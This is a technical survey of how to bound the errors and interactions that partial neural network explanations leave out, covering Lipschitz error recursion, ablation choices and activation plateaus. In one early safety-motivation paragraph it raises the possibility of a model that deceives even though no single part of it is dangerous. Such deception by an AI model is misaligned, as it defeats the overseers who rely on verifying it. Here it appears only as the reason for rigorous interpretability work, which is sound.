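# Worst-case bounds on unexplained interactions in neural network explanations

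## What an explanation leaves out, and what it means to bound it

Mechanistic interpretability research studies the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how the network produces its outputs. Its explanations are nearly always partial. A researcher may explain a few dozen components of a language model, or most of the activity in one layer, and leave the rest undescribed. The undescribed parts still run, and they enter the same sums and products as the parts the researcher understands, so they can change the output. Several lines of work try to bound the size of that change, some by mathematical proof and others by experiment.

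### Layers, features and circuits

A neural network computes in stages called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The numbers a layer produces on a particular input are called its activations.

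Most language models are transformers, in which the layers share a running total called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a communication channel through the whole model. The input text enters first, and then each component reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back. The components are attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Because they all share the stream, any component can influence any later one, whether or not an explanation includes them.

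A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning, such as "this text is in Arabic". Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers commonly train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A circuit is a subset of the network's components or features that researchers think produces a particular behavior.

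### Explanation and remainder

An explanation, for present purposes, is a simplified account that is precise enough to predict outputs or to pick out the parts that matter. If f is the network and g is the simpler function, then

f(x) = g(x) + r(x),

where r is the remainder. The equation holds for any g whatsoever, good or bad, because r is simply the difference. What matters is how much anyone knows about r.

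Remainders are substantial in practice. Li and Subramani used published sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found that the share of variance left unexplained ranged from 6% at the first layer to 53% at a late one. To preserve the model's outputs, they computed the missing part on each input and added it back as a fixed quantity. *Circuit Tracing* introduces replacement models, which substitute more interpretable components for the parts of the network they approximate. Here too, the approximation errors can be added back, which gives a "local" version that behaves identically to the original, but only on the input that supplied the errors, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes. Another input has a different remainder, and exact agreement on the first input does not limit that remainder's size.

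### Interactions

A remainder would be fairly easy to deal with if its effect simply added to the effect of the explained part. Often it does not. Suppose f depends on two quantities a and b, and let 0 stand for the absence of either. Their interaction, or cross term, is

f(a,b) − f(a,0) − f(0,b) + f(0,0).

Regrouping the terms gives the effect of a when b is present, minus the effect of a when b is absent. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the interaction the same way, as the change that one variable's presence makes to another's contribution. For a linear function the interaction is always 0.

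Now take f = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). With both inputs off, the sum is −1 and the output is 0. With only one input on, the sum and the output are both 0. With both on, the output is 1. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which is the whole effect of switching both inputs on. A researcher who switched on one input at a time would record two zeros and could reasonably conclude that neither input matters. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) proves more generally that if neither of two components has a first-order effect, then no quantity of gradients and single-component measurements, however they are analyzed, can distinguish a network with an interaction between them from a network without one.

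Interactions can also be negative, as happens when parts are redundant. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give the example of a classifier that detects French. Replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English word barely changes the output, while replacing every word reverses it. For two parts that are each sufficient to produce an output of 1, the formula gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. MacLeod et al. point out that anyone who does not measure interactions is assuming they are 0. As an easy check, they suggest removing several components together and comparing the result with the sum of the separate effects. A mismatch shows that some interaction exists, but a match is weaker evidence that none does, since several interactions may have cancelled.

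More inputs add interactions among three, four or more of them. *NObSP* (2026) gives the standard expansion as the sum of a constant, a term for each input, a term for each pair, and higher-order terms. It obtains the pure pair effect by subtracting the individual effects from the joint effect.

### Why a list of features is not enough

The interest in bounding what an explanation leaves out comes largely from safety. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wants to establish claims such as "a model will never lie". Such claims must hold in the worst case and on unfamiliar inputs, whereas ordinary machine learning deals with expected values over a distribution of inputs. Olah suggests, in what he labels a highly speculative idea, that researchers could enumerate a complete set of features to gain some understanding of everything the model might do. In the simplest version, they would list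 the features, check each for danger, and declare the model safe if none were dangerous.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that a system may deceive even if no part of it is dangerous alone, just as the danger of single atoms is a poor guide to the danger of what they can form together. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay written in a personal capacity by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that a catalog of features describes the whole model only if everything the model computes passes through explicit features. For example, a chess-playing network might follow the rule for how knights move by using many circuits and heuristics, without any feature that represents the rule.

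A good bound would answer a fair part of this. A check of the listed features and their separate effects is still useful evidence if the remainder and the unlisted interactions provably cannot change the output by much, but it establishes very little if they can change it a lot. No bound on a network's internals would settle the essay's further worry about interactions between a model and its environment. There are far too many interactions between features to inspect one at a time. The Gemma dictionaries in Li and Subramani's experiments hold 425,984 features across 26 layers, which makes about 91 billion pairs, not counting triples.

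### Every case, the average case and the cases somebody ran

A worst-case bound is a limit proved to hold for every case considered, however unlikely. A claim about an average over a distribution can be true even if there are rare, terrible failures. A test result describes the cases tested and supports statistical inferences about others drawn in the same way. For example, if a network fails on one input in a million, its average accuracy is 99.9999% and a test on 1,000 random inputs will almost certainly find no failures, but the claim that it never fails is false.

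A proof can bound a network's average performance over inputs rather than its performance on the worst input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove theorems of the form "the average score over this distribution is at least b". Such a theorem has no sampling error, but it can hold even if the network gets some inputs wrong. They apply worst-case assumptions to the unexplained parts of the network, which they set to the values that hurt performance most.

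Measurements of interaction need the same care. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) keeps or drops features at random and measures the share of variation in behavior that remains after fitting the best possible sum of individual effects. A value of 0.05 means that individual effects account for 95% of the variation. In the ReLU example, with each input on half the time, the leftover share is one third, even though interaction produced the entire jump from 0 to 1 when the comparison was with both inputs off. Both figures are correct, because the first averages over random combinations of inputs and the second measures the change from a single baseline. A leftover share of 5% is also an average, so it doesn't limit how large the interaction can be for a particular combination of features.

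### Ablation and what goes in the gap

Experiments on remainders mostly use ablation, which removes or replaces a component's contribution to see whether the output changes. A transformer has no natural "off" value for a component, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement value. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the component's average over a reference set of inputs, and resampling ablation uses the component's value on another, randomly drawn input.

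The choice of ablation method can change the output even in the toy example, where x2 is normally 0 or 1 equally often. When x1 is held at 1, zero ablation of x2 gives an output of 0. Mean ablation sets x2 to 0.5, a value it never normally takes, and gives 0.5. Resampling x2 gives 0 half the time and 1 the other half.

In real models, the choice of replacement seems to matter little when researchers ablate the explained parts. The three replacements gave results within seven points of each other in *Through the Looking Glass*, and Li and Subramani found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation for circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The choice matters a great deal when researchers keep the explained parts and replace everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* reports that the prediction then survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation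 and 3% under resampling. Zero ablation makes the explanation look better than it should because it also deletes the components that were pushing against the predicted answer, so that answer's score can end up higher than in the intact model. Resampling is a harder test, but it only tries random draws. Adversarial ablation is harder still because it uses optimization to find the replacement that changes the output most.

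### Multiplying out the errors

Proofs start from the algebra instead. Suppose part of a network multiplies three matrices, and an explanation approximates each of them, so that each is an explained part A plus an error E. Then

(A1 + E1)(A2 + E2)(A3 + E3) = A1A2A3
+ E1A2A3 + A1E2A3 + A1A2E3
+ E1E2A3 + E1A2E3 + A1E2E3
+ E1E2E3.

The explanation covers A1A2A3. Each of the other seven terms contains an error multiplied by explained parts, other errors, or both. With n factors, each term takes either the A or the E from every factor, so there are 2^n terms, and 2^n − 1 of them contain an error. Ten factors give 1,023 terms with errors. These terms may largely cancel when added together, or they may reinforce each other, and the sizes of the Es alone do not determine which.

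A prover who lacks that knowledge has to pessimize, which means assuming that the unknown quantity takes the most harmful value the known facts allow. This requires a measure of size. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and it equals the largest singular value. The matrix M with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has spectral norm 3, because it triples the length of (1, 0) and stretches no vector by more. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which for M is √10, or about 3.16. It is never below the spectral norm and is easier to compute, so it serves as a looser substitute. The Lipschitz constant extends this idea to functions in general. It is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For multiplication by M it is 3, and applying ReLU afterwards cannot raise it, because ReLU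 never moves two numbers further apart.

If a remainder of length 0.1 enters M, the output moves by between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on the remainder's direction. If we know only the length, the tightest bound we can give is 0.3. The bound is similarly loose in the ReLU example. ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) has a Lipschitz constant of √2, and the points (0,0) and (1,1) are √2 apart, so the output can change by at most 2 between them, but it actually changes by 1.

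Taking the worst case of each term separately adds another kind of slack. Suppose y can be anything from −1 to 1. The sum y + (−y) is always 0, but each term has a minimum of −1, so treating the terms as unrelated proves only that the sum is at least −2. Reaching −2 would require y to be −1 and 1 at once.

The spectral norm of the matrix product is at most the product of the spectral norms. If every A has norm 1 and every E has norm 0.1, the three terms with one error contribute at most 0.3 in total, those with two errors 0.03, and the last 0.001, for a limit of 0.331. Having many cross terms therefore does not by itself make a bound useless, since terms with several small errors are tiny. Whether 0.331 is good enough depends on how far the network's top answer leads the runner-up. A lead of 2 is safe from an error of that size, but with a lead of 0.2 the proof does not establish which answer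 comes out, even if the true error is 0.01.

A bound is vacuous if it is true but useless. The standard example is "accuracy is at least 0%", which anyone can prove without looking at the network. Gross and colleagues contrast this with running the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most compute. Work on bounds looks for a feasible method between these two extremes, but the resulting bounds are often vacuous. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) still reports vacuous bounds for a full language model, though not for single MLP layers. Long chains of computation are a large part of the problem. With the same norms of 1 and 0.1, the limit on the error exceeds the limit on the explained product at the eighth factor.

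## Layer-by-layer norm and Lipschitz bounds and their growth with depth

Writing out every cross term becomes unwieldy after a few factors, and the algebra only works for layers that multiply by a matrix. Using Lipschitz constants is shorter and also handles nonlinear layers. This method tracks only the size of the error so far and bounds how much each layer can enlarge it.

### The error recursion

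Suppose layer l of a network computes the function f_l, and an explanation replaces it with a simpler function g_l. Let a_l be the real network's activations after layer l, b_l the explanation's activations, and e_l the distance between the two. Both start from the same input, so e_0 = 0. Adding and subtracting f_l(b_{l−1}) gives

a_l − b_l = [f_l(a_{l−1}) − f_l(b_{l−1})] + [f_l(b_{l−1}) − g_l(b_{l−1})].

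The first bracket is the old error after it has passed through the real layer. If the layer has Lipschitz constant K_l, the length of this bracket is at most K_l e_{l−1}. The second bracket is the new error, the difference between the layer and its explanation on the same input. Let δ_l be an upper limit on its length. By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

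e_l ≤ K_l e_{l−1} + δ_l.

After two layers the limit is K_2 δ_1 + δ_2, and after three it is K_3 K_2 δ_1 + K_3 δ_2 + δ_3. After L layers,

e_L ≤ sum over l from 1 to L of δ_l × (K_{l+1} × K_{l+2} × ... × K_L).

The formula multiplies each layer's new error by the constants of all later layers. It covers interactions between errors in different layers without listing them, because K_l is the constant for the real layer, including the parts nobody has explained.

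The bound δ_l has to hold at the explanation's activations b_{l−1}, which the real network may never produce. If we add and subtract g_l(a_{l−1}) instead, δ_l bounds the error on real activations, and the recursion uses the explanation's Lipschitz constant. In both cases, δ_l has to hold for every input the claim covers, so an average reconstruction error is not enough.

Suppose δ is 0.01 at each of 32 layers. If every K is 1, the errors add up and the bound is 0.32. If every K is 1.1, the bound is about 2.0. If every K is 2, it is about 43 million, and half of that comes from the first layer, whose error can double 31 times. Bringing the bound back to 0.32 with K = 2 would require each layer's explanation to be accurate to about 7 × 10^−11. If every K is 0.9, the bound stays below 0.1 however many layers there are.

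### Residual layers, attention and normalization

In a transformer, 2 is an optimistic value for K. A residual layer outputs x + g(x), where g is the attention or MLP block that reads from the residual stream. For any two inputs x and y,

|x + g(x) − y − g(y)| ≤ |x − y| + |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ (1 + Lip(g)) |x − y|,

where Lip(g) is the Lipschitz constant of g. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, derive this from a rule for networks with skip connections in general: multiply the constants along each path from input to output, then add up the paths. With n residual blocks there are 2^n paths, since a signal can go through each block or around it. If every block has a constant of 1, the limit doubles each time. A 32-layer transformer has 64 such blocks, which gives a factor of 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19.

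The doubling can happen: when g(x) = x, the output is 2x, so every distance doubles. But if g(x) = −x, the output is always 0 and the true constant is 0, while the rule still gives 2, because it depends only on the constant of g and not on whether the block reinforces the stream or cancels it.

Attention is harder to bound because no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. An attention head gives each position it reads a score, which is the dot product of a "query" vector from the reading position and a "key" vector from the position being read. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the positions' "value" vectors. Suppose a head reads two positions, one with key and value both equal to t and the other with both equal to −t. For a query q, the output is t × tanh(qt), which has a slope of t² at q = 0.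 A small error in a query near 0 therefore stays about the same size when t is 1 but grows about 10,000 times larger when t is 100, and t can be arbitrarily large.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this hardly matters in practice, because a model has finitely many possible inputs and their size is therefore bounded. The constant is then finite, but it can still be enormous. Luo and colleagues restate a bound by Castin and colleagues for input vectors of norm at most r. For large r, the bound grows in proportion to r²√n, where n is the number of positions.

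Most transformers also normalize the vectors that enter each block, which can tighten the bound in one way and loosen it in another. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the entries are almost equal, the standard deviation is close to 0, and dividing by it magnifies any error. Implementations therefore add a small constant ε to the variance, and *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that the layer has a finite Lipschitz constant as long as ε is fixed above 0. With the common choice ε = 0.00001, the largest magnification is 1/√ε, or about 316.

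Normalization helps by keeping a vector with d entries no longer than √d, apart from any learned rescaling. This limit is the r that the attention bound needs, and it is about 27.7 for vectors with 768 entries. With 1,000 positions and both weight norms in Castin and colleagues' formula set to 1, the bound for one head is about 84,000. Multiplying by 316 for the normalization gives more than 26 million for a single attention block.

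### Better estimates, and why exact ones are hard

Christian Szegedy and colleagues applied the product bound to neural networks in 2013, in the paper that named adversarial examples, which are inputs with barely perceptible changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Szegedy's team treated the network as a chain of operators, bounded how much each could amplify a change, and found the bounds to be large. For a plain feedforward network with ReLU, the bound is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices.

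That product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one matrix triples the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, and the next matrix does the reverse. Their norms multiply to 9, but together they stretch every vector by exactly 3.

Virmaux and Scaman used this observation in their 2018 method SeqLip, which checks how closely neighboring matrices can align, given the possible effects of the ReLUs between them. For wide layers with random, independent directions, the correction divides the bound by about π at each junction between layers, which would be a factor of more than 10^15 over 32 layers. Luo and colleagues caution that this is only a guide, because the directions in real networks are not independent. LipSDP, a 2019 method by Fazlyab and colleagues, analyzes the layers jointly. The slope of a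 ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, and LipSDP searches for the smallest constant it can certify from those limits.

Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for two-layer ReLU networks, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) showed that even approximating the constant is hard for two other ways of measuring distance. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly the network's size if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time.

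The obstacle remains without that hypothesis. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that approximating the Lipschitz constant of three-layer ReLU networks within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Computing the constant exactly is hard even for convex networks. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, consider networks with one hidden layer whose output is the sum of its ReLUs. Minimizing such a function is tractable, but deciding whether its Lipschitz constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete.

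These theorems are about the hardest networks of each kind. An exact calculation may still be feasible for a particular small network, and Jordan and Dimakis give a method for this, LipMIP, that uses integer programming. Loose upper bounds are also easy to compute, which is why the product of norms is still used.

### Constants that hold near one input

A global Lipschitz constant covers every pair of inputs, while a local one covers only pairs inside some region, such as a ball around a particular input, and can be much smaller. In a small enough ball, most ReLUs do not switch between on and off. If none switches, the network is a linear map there, and its constant is the norm of one matrix. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) uses local constants for attention because no global one exists.

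*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) gives some of the tightest recent estimates. It goes through the layers in order. At each layer, it computes the range of values each neuron can take for inputs in the ball and uses that range to narrow the limits on the neuron's slope. It then solves a small optimization problem and passes the next layer a matrix that summarizes the earlier layers. Its running time grows linearly with depth, while LipSDP's grows exponentially. SeqLip gave no answer within 10 minutes for a network of only 5 layers with 40 neurons each.

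Xu and Sivaranjani's tests go up to 70 layers of 120 neurons each, or about a million weights. For a randomly generated network with 30 layers, the product of norms was 3 × 10^10. The gradient at the center of the ball had a norm of 0.0015, and the true local constant cannot be below that. As they shrank the ball, the certified bound fell by many orders of magnitude and approached 0.0015, so for small balls the product of norms was too large by a factor of about 2 × 10^13. The gain was much smaller for a trained network, a digit classifier with three hidden layers that was trained to be smooth. There, the method certified input changes on average 6 times as large as the product of norms could.

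None of these networks contains attention, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave even convolutional and residual networks to future work.

A local constant is also awkward to use in the error recursion. If it holds only within a distance of 0.1 from the real activations, we can use it only after proving that the error from earlier layers is at most 0.1. If the earlier bounds are too loose to prove this, we can't use the small constant, even if the true error is tiny. Each local constant also holds only in a ball around one input's activations, so a claim about all inputs requires enough balls to cover them, and in a space with many dimensions that number is enormous.

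### Training networks to have small constants

One can train a network to keep its Lipschitz constants small instead of measuring them after training. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this with transformers of up to 145 million parameters, which required several changes to the architecture.

They replaced the residual sum x + g(x) with a weighted average. In a network with N residual connections, each layer outputs ((N − 1)/N)x + (1/N)g(x). If g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the average, and the bound no longer doubles at each layer. They rescaled attention so that its Lipschitz constant is 1 when its inputs have a norm of at most 1, and they removed layer normalization. After every training step, they limited the norm of each weight matrix to a chosen maximum.

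To bound the whole network, they first bound the size of the activations at every layer, then use those bounds to bound the constant of each block. They measure vectors by the root mean square of their entries and take the largest value over all positions in the text, so their constants are not directly comparable with Euclidean ones.

The largest models learned to predict the next token, a word or word fragment, in internet text. The paper's July 2025 version gives these results:

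| Cap on each matrix's norm | Bound for the whole network | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| No cap (ordinary baseline) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The model with a bound of 10 has a much higher loss than the baseline (5.05 against 3.28), which means that it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 156 equally likely tokens instead of 27. The model that matches the baseline needed four times as much training text, and its bound is useless because it allows an error of 10^−10 at the input to become 10^254 at the output.

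The 145M-parameter model has 24 residual connections, so 10^264 is an average factor of 10^11 per connection, or 10^22 for each layer of one attention block and one MLP block. Later attention blocks account for more of the total, because the limit on an attention block grows with the size of its inputs, and the only guaranteed limit on that size is another product over the earlier layers. In operation the model stayed far from these extremes, with a largest activation of 160 over 393,000 tokens, compared with 148,480 for the baseline.

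Smaller networks lost much less performance. Newhouse and colleagues trained an image classifier with a bound of 15.2 that matched the 45% accuracy of an ordinary one with a bound of 7,618.8. The classifier with the smaller bound also kept more of its accuracy on images altered to fool it. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, although they warn that the baseline may not have been well tuned. It is therefore unclear whether the performance loss at 145 million parameters is inherent in predicting internet text or comes from this way of building and bounding the network.

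Capping the norm of each weight matrix apparently need not hurt performance. In *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026) held the spectral norm of every hidden weight matrix fixed throughout training in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, an 8-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and a 200-layer model. All three did better than the same models trained with two standard optimizers. But the Lipschitz constant of the whole network can still grow with depth. In their tests, a cap of about 2 worked best, on a scale that adjusts for the matrix's shape. An MLP block with two such matrices and a ReLU between them can have a Lipschitz constant of 4. Adding an ordinary residual connection raises the bound to 5, which compounds to about 2.3 × 10^22 over 32 such blocks.

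In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) build a residual MLP layer that computes x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), which is a gradient descent step on a convex function. If the step size τ is at most 2 divided by the squared norm of W, the layer never increases the distance between two inputs, whereas the general bound for residual layers would allow an increase by a factor of up to 3. They build attention in a similar way and prove that the resulting transformers can approximate any function of the appropriate kind with Lipschitz constant 1.

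The theorem does not determine how large such a network would have to be or whether training would produce it. The constant of 1 applies only to changes in the vector at the position making the prediction, with the rest of the text held fixed. For changes to the rest of the text, the proof shows only that some finite constant exists. An explanation usually has errors at every position, so it would need both constants.

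### What a small constant would buy an explanation

Suppose an explanation of the model with a bound of 10 reproduces each of the model's 24 blocks to within 0.01. The weighted average divides each new error by 24, and no later residual connection enlarges it, so the errors add up to at most 0.01 after all 24 blocks. The final stage can multiply this by about 10, so the output error is at most about 0.1. With ordinary residual connections and blocks with Lipschitz constant 1, the limit before the final stage would be 0.01 × (2^24 − 1), or about 168,000.

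The figure of 0.1 is a root-mean-square value over the scores for all possible next tokens, so it allows a large change in any single score. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one token's score could change by 22 while every other score stayed the same, and the root-mean-square change would still be only 0.1. Guaranteeing which token scores highest would require a separate bound on the differences between individual scores.

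A small Lipschitz constant alone does not guarantee much robustness. Newhouse and colleagues cite the observation that dividing all of a classifier's scores by L reduces its constant from L to 1. The predictions stay the same, but the top answer's lead also shrinks by a factor of L, so the classifier is no more robust. Brau and colleagues present a guarantee that the top answer cannot change until the input has moved by at least the lead divided by the product of √2 and the constant. Training therefore has to produce large leads as well as a small constant.

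Explanations would also have to become more accurate. Even the 6% of variance left unexplained in Li and Subramani's best layer corresponds to a typical error of about a quarter of the activations' spread. An error of 0.25 in every block would raise the limit from 0.1 to 2.5, and the recursion requires the worst error, which is larger than the typical one. Enforced constants don't help with existing models, because their weights and residual connections are fixed.

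## Why measured errors stay far below the bounds

The error recursion has to allow for the case where every layer amplifies the incoming error as much as it can and every new error points in the same direction as the earlier ones. In measurements on real networks, neither usually happens, so the errors that reach the output are far smaller than the bounds.

### How errors add and multiply

Suppose an explanation makes 100 separate errors, each of which moves the same output up or down by 0.01. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the total error is 1. If the signs are random and independent, the variances add up to 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, so the typical total is √0.01 = 0.1. The probability that all 100 signs agree is then 2^−99, or about 1 in 6 × 10^29. Error vectors add up similarly, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular.

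Errors can also cancel more thoroughly than they would by chance. *Echo* (2026) describes a way to compress the numbers that several processors exchange while running a language model together, which adds a rounding error at each of N points. The method feeds the errors back so that later ones offset earlier ones. The individual errors don't shrink, so a bound that adds up their sizes still grows in proportion to N, but the running total stays below a constant. This guarantee depends on deliberately designed feedback, which the errors in an explanation lack.

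The slack is much larger in products. Take 12 large square matrices with d rows each, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Each has a spectral norm of about 2, so the product of the norms is about 2^12 = 4,096. Mathematicians call these Ginibre matrices, and they know how their products behave. Penson and Życzkowski (2011), in *Product of Ginibre matrices*, give an exact formula for the distribution of the squared singular values of a product of s such matrices, in the limit of large d. The upper end of that distribution, as *Generating random density matrices* (2010) notes, is

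(s + 1)^(s+1) / s^s.

For a single matrix, the squared spectral norm is 4, so the norm is 2. For a product of 12 matrices, the squared norm is about 34, so the norm is about 5.8, roughly 700 times smaller than the bound. For 100 matrices, the norm is only about 16.5, while the bound exceeds 10^30.

As in the earlier two-matrix example, the norm of the product is smaller than the product of the norms because the directions that the matrices stretch most do not line up. If a vector is chosen independently of the matrices, each matrix multiplies its squared length by about 1 on average, so the vector keeps about the same length through all 12. An error of length 0.01 typically stays near 0.01 and can never exceed 0.058, but the product of the norms allows it to reach 41.

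Training could line up the favored directions of successive layers, so this example does not show what happens in a trained network. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares the strongest stretching in each layer with the stretching of the whole stack in two small Pythia language models. During training, the stretching of the whole stack settles early, while that of single layers keeps changing. The stretching of single layers therefore does not determine the stretching of the whole stack, at least on the eight prompts tested.

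### Noise that fades with depth

Some networks shrink errors relative to the signal. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) added random noise to the input of one layer of VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier. The noise vector was 10% as long as the layer's input vector. The noise shrank rapidly relative to the signal as it passed through the later layers.

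Their explanation starts with a single matrix M that has d columns and Frobenius norm F. If random noise is a fraction ε as long as the input x, the relative error in the output is about

ε × F|x| / (√d |Mx|).

Multiplying a signal x by a matrix M reduces its relative error ε if the error is random noise and M stretches x more than it stretches an average vector. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) triples the signal (1, 0) but stretches random noise by a factor of about 2.24, so noise of 10% becomes 7.5%. But if the signal is (0, 1) and the error is (0.1, 0), the same matrix increases the error from 10% to 30%.

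Arora and colleagues found that trained layers amplify real signals much more, relative to noise, than layers with random weights do. They used this to prove bounds on how well a network performs on new data. Earlier bounds of this kind multiplied the norms of the layers, and the best of them was about 10^15 for VGG-19, far larger than a bound based on counting parameters.

Their proof depends on two conditions that an explanation does not normally meet. They compressed each weight matrix with a randomized procedure designed to make the resulting error behave like Gaussian noise. They also measured the favorable stretching on the training data and left its extension to all inputs for future work.

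Theorems that do not use measurements of the particular network can be very loose for language models too. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, apply a general theorem to texts of 256 tokens. The theorem allows up to 1,024 highly influential tokens, four times as many as the text contains, while they measured between 5 and 10.

### Layers that correct errors

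A nonlinear layer can remove an error completely. Suppose a feature should be either 0 or 1, and a layer computes

h(x) = ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5).

The function maps every value of 0.25 or less to 0 and every value of 0.75 or more to 1. In between, it rises with a slope of 2, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. For nine such layers, the Lipschitz bound allows an error of 0.2 to grow to about 102, but if both inputs are at most 0.25, the first layer reduces the error to 0. The bound is nearly right for the inputs 0.499 and 0.501, which become 0 and 1 after nine layers. Their distance grows by a factor of 500, and the bound allows a factor of 512.

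Networks may need error-correcting layers if they use superposition, which means representing more features than the activations have dimensions. The feature directions cannot all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of others. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, construct networks that compute logical functions of such features. In their simplest construction, the disturbance may grow exponentially with depth. They fix this by following each computing layer with an error-correcting layer that divides the disturbance by a large factor. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the corrected network with d neurons per layer can track about d^1.5 features through many layers.

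The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which few features are active. In that fraction, so many disturbances may add up in the same place that the correcting layer cannot remove them. The construction also assumes that every feature is either on or off, which Hänni and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in real networks.

### Plateaus in language models

The response of real language models to changed activations resembles h. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small and measured the effect on the next-token predictions. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. They found no such plateau when they started from artificial random activations.

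The plateaus end abruptly. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved gradually from one prompt's activation to another's and typically crossed a single boundary, although hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates switched along the way. The plateaus are therefore much larger than the regions in which no gate switches, where local Lipschitz constants are easiest to compute. Models with random weights had no plateaus, and the boundaries grew sharper with training and with model size. A sharper boundary amplifies small differences more, so training can make typical errors less harmful while also increasing the true Lipschitz constant.

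Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, traced the effect in GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more. When they held the MLP outputs fixed, the plateaus vanished, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of structure in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also made artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Many layers shrank these, whereas real activations generally grow from layer to layer. After enough layers, the artificial activations grew at nearly the normal rate, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as gradual error correction.

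The protection varies by direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested six models and found that some directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as others. They built likely feature directions from pairs of prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", then compared each direction with mixtures of two. After adjusting for each direction's sensitivity, they fitted an exponent p to the results, where p = 2 would mean that only the overall length of the perturbation matters. They found that p was about 2.3 for likely features and about 2 for random directions. At 2.3, an even mixture of two features has to be about 5% larger than a single feature to leave the plateau.

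The difference is small, but it is in the direction expected from error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that the plateaus could have another cause, such as a general tendency of layers to push activations back toward their normal values.

### Errors in every layer at once

Most of these experiments disturb one layer, but an explanation makes errors in all of them. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits, is a closer comparison. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much each layer of several Qwen3 models enlarges the error it receives, relative to the signal. This is a measured counterpart of the Lipschitz constant in the error recursion. In the middle layers, the smaller models kept enlarging the error, while the larger ones left it about the same or slightly reduced it. The error inherited from earlier layers was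 larger throughout than the error each layer added, so errors accumulate even in models that do not amplify them.

Amplification also depends on the size of the error. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) measures how perturbations of two sizes grow through a language model. At a size of 0.1, some directions grew much more than others, as expected from the singular values. At 10^−10, every direction tested grew by a similar and very large factor by the later layers, partly because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic. An error that small may still be harmless at the output, but the growth factor measured at one size does not reliably predict the growth factor at another.

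### Errors that are not random

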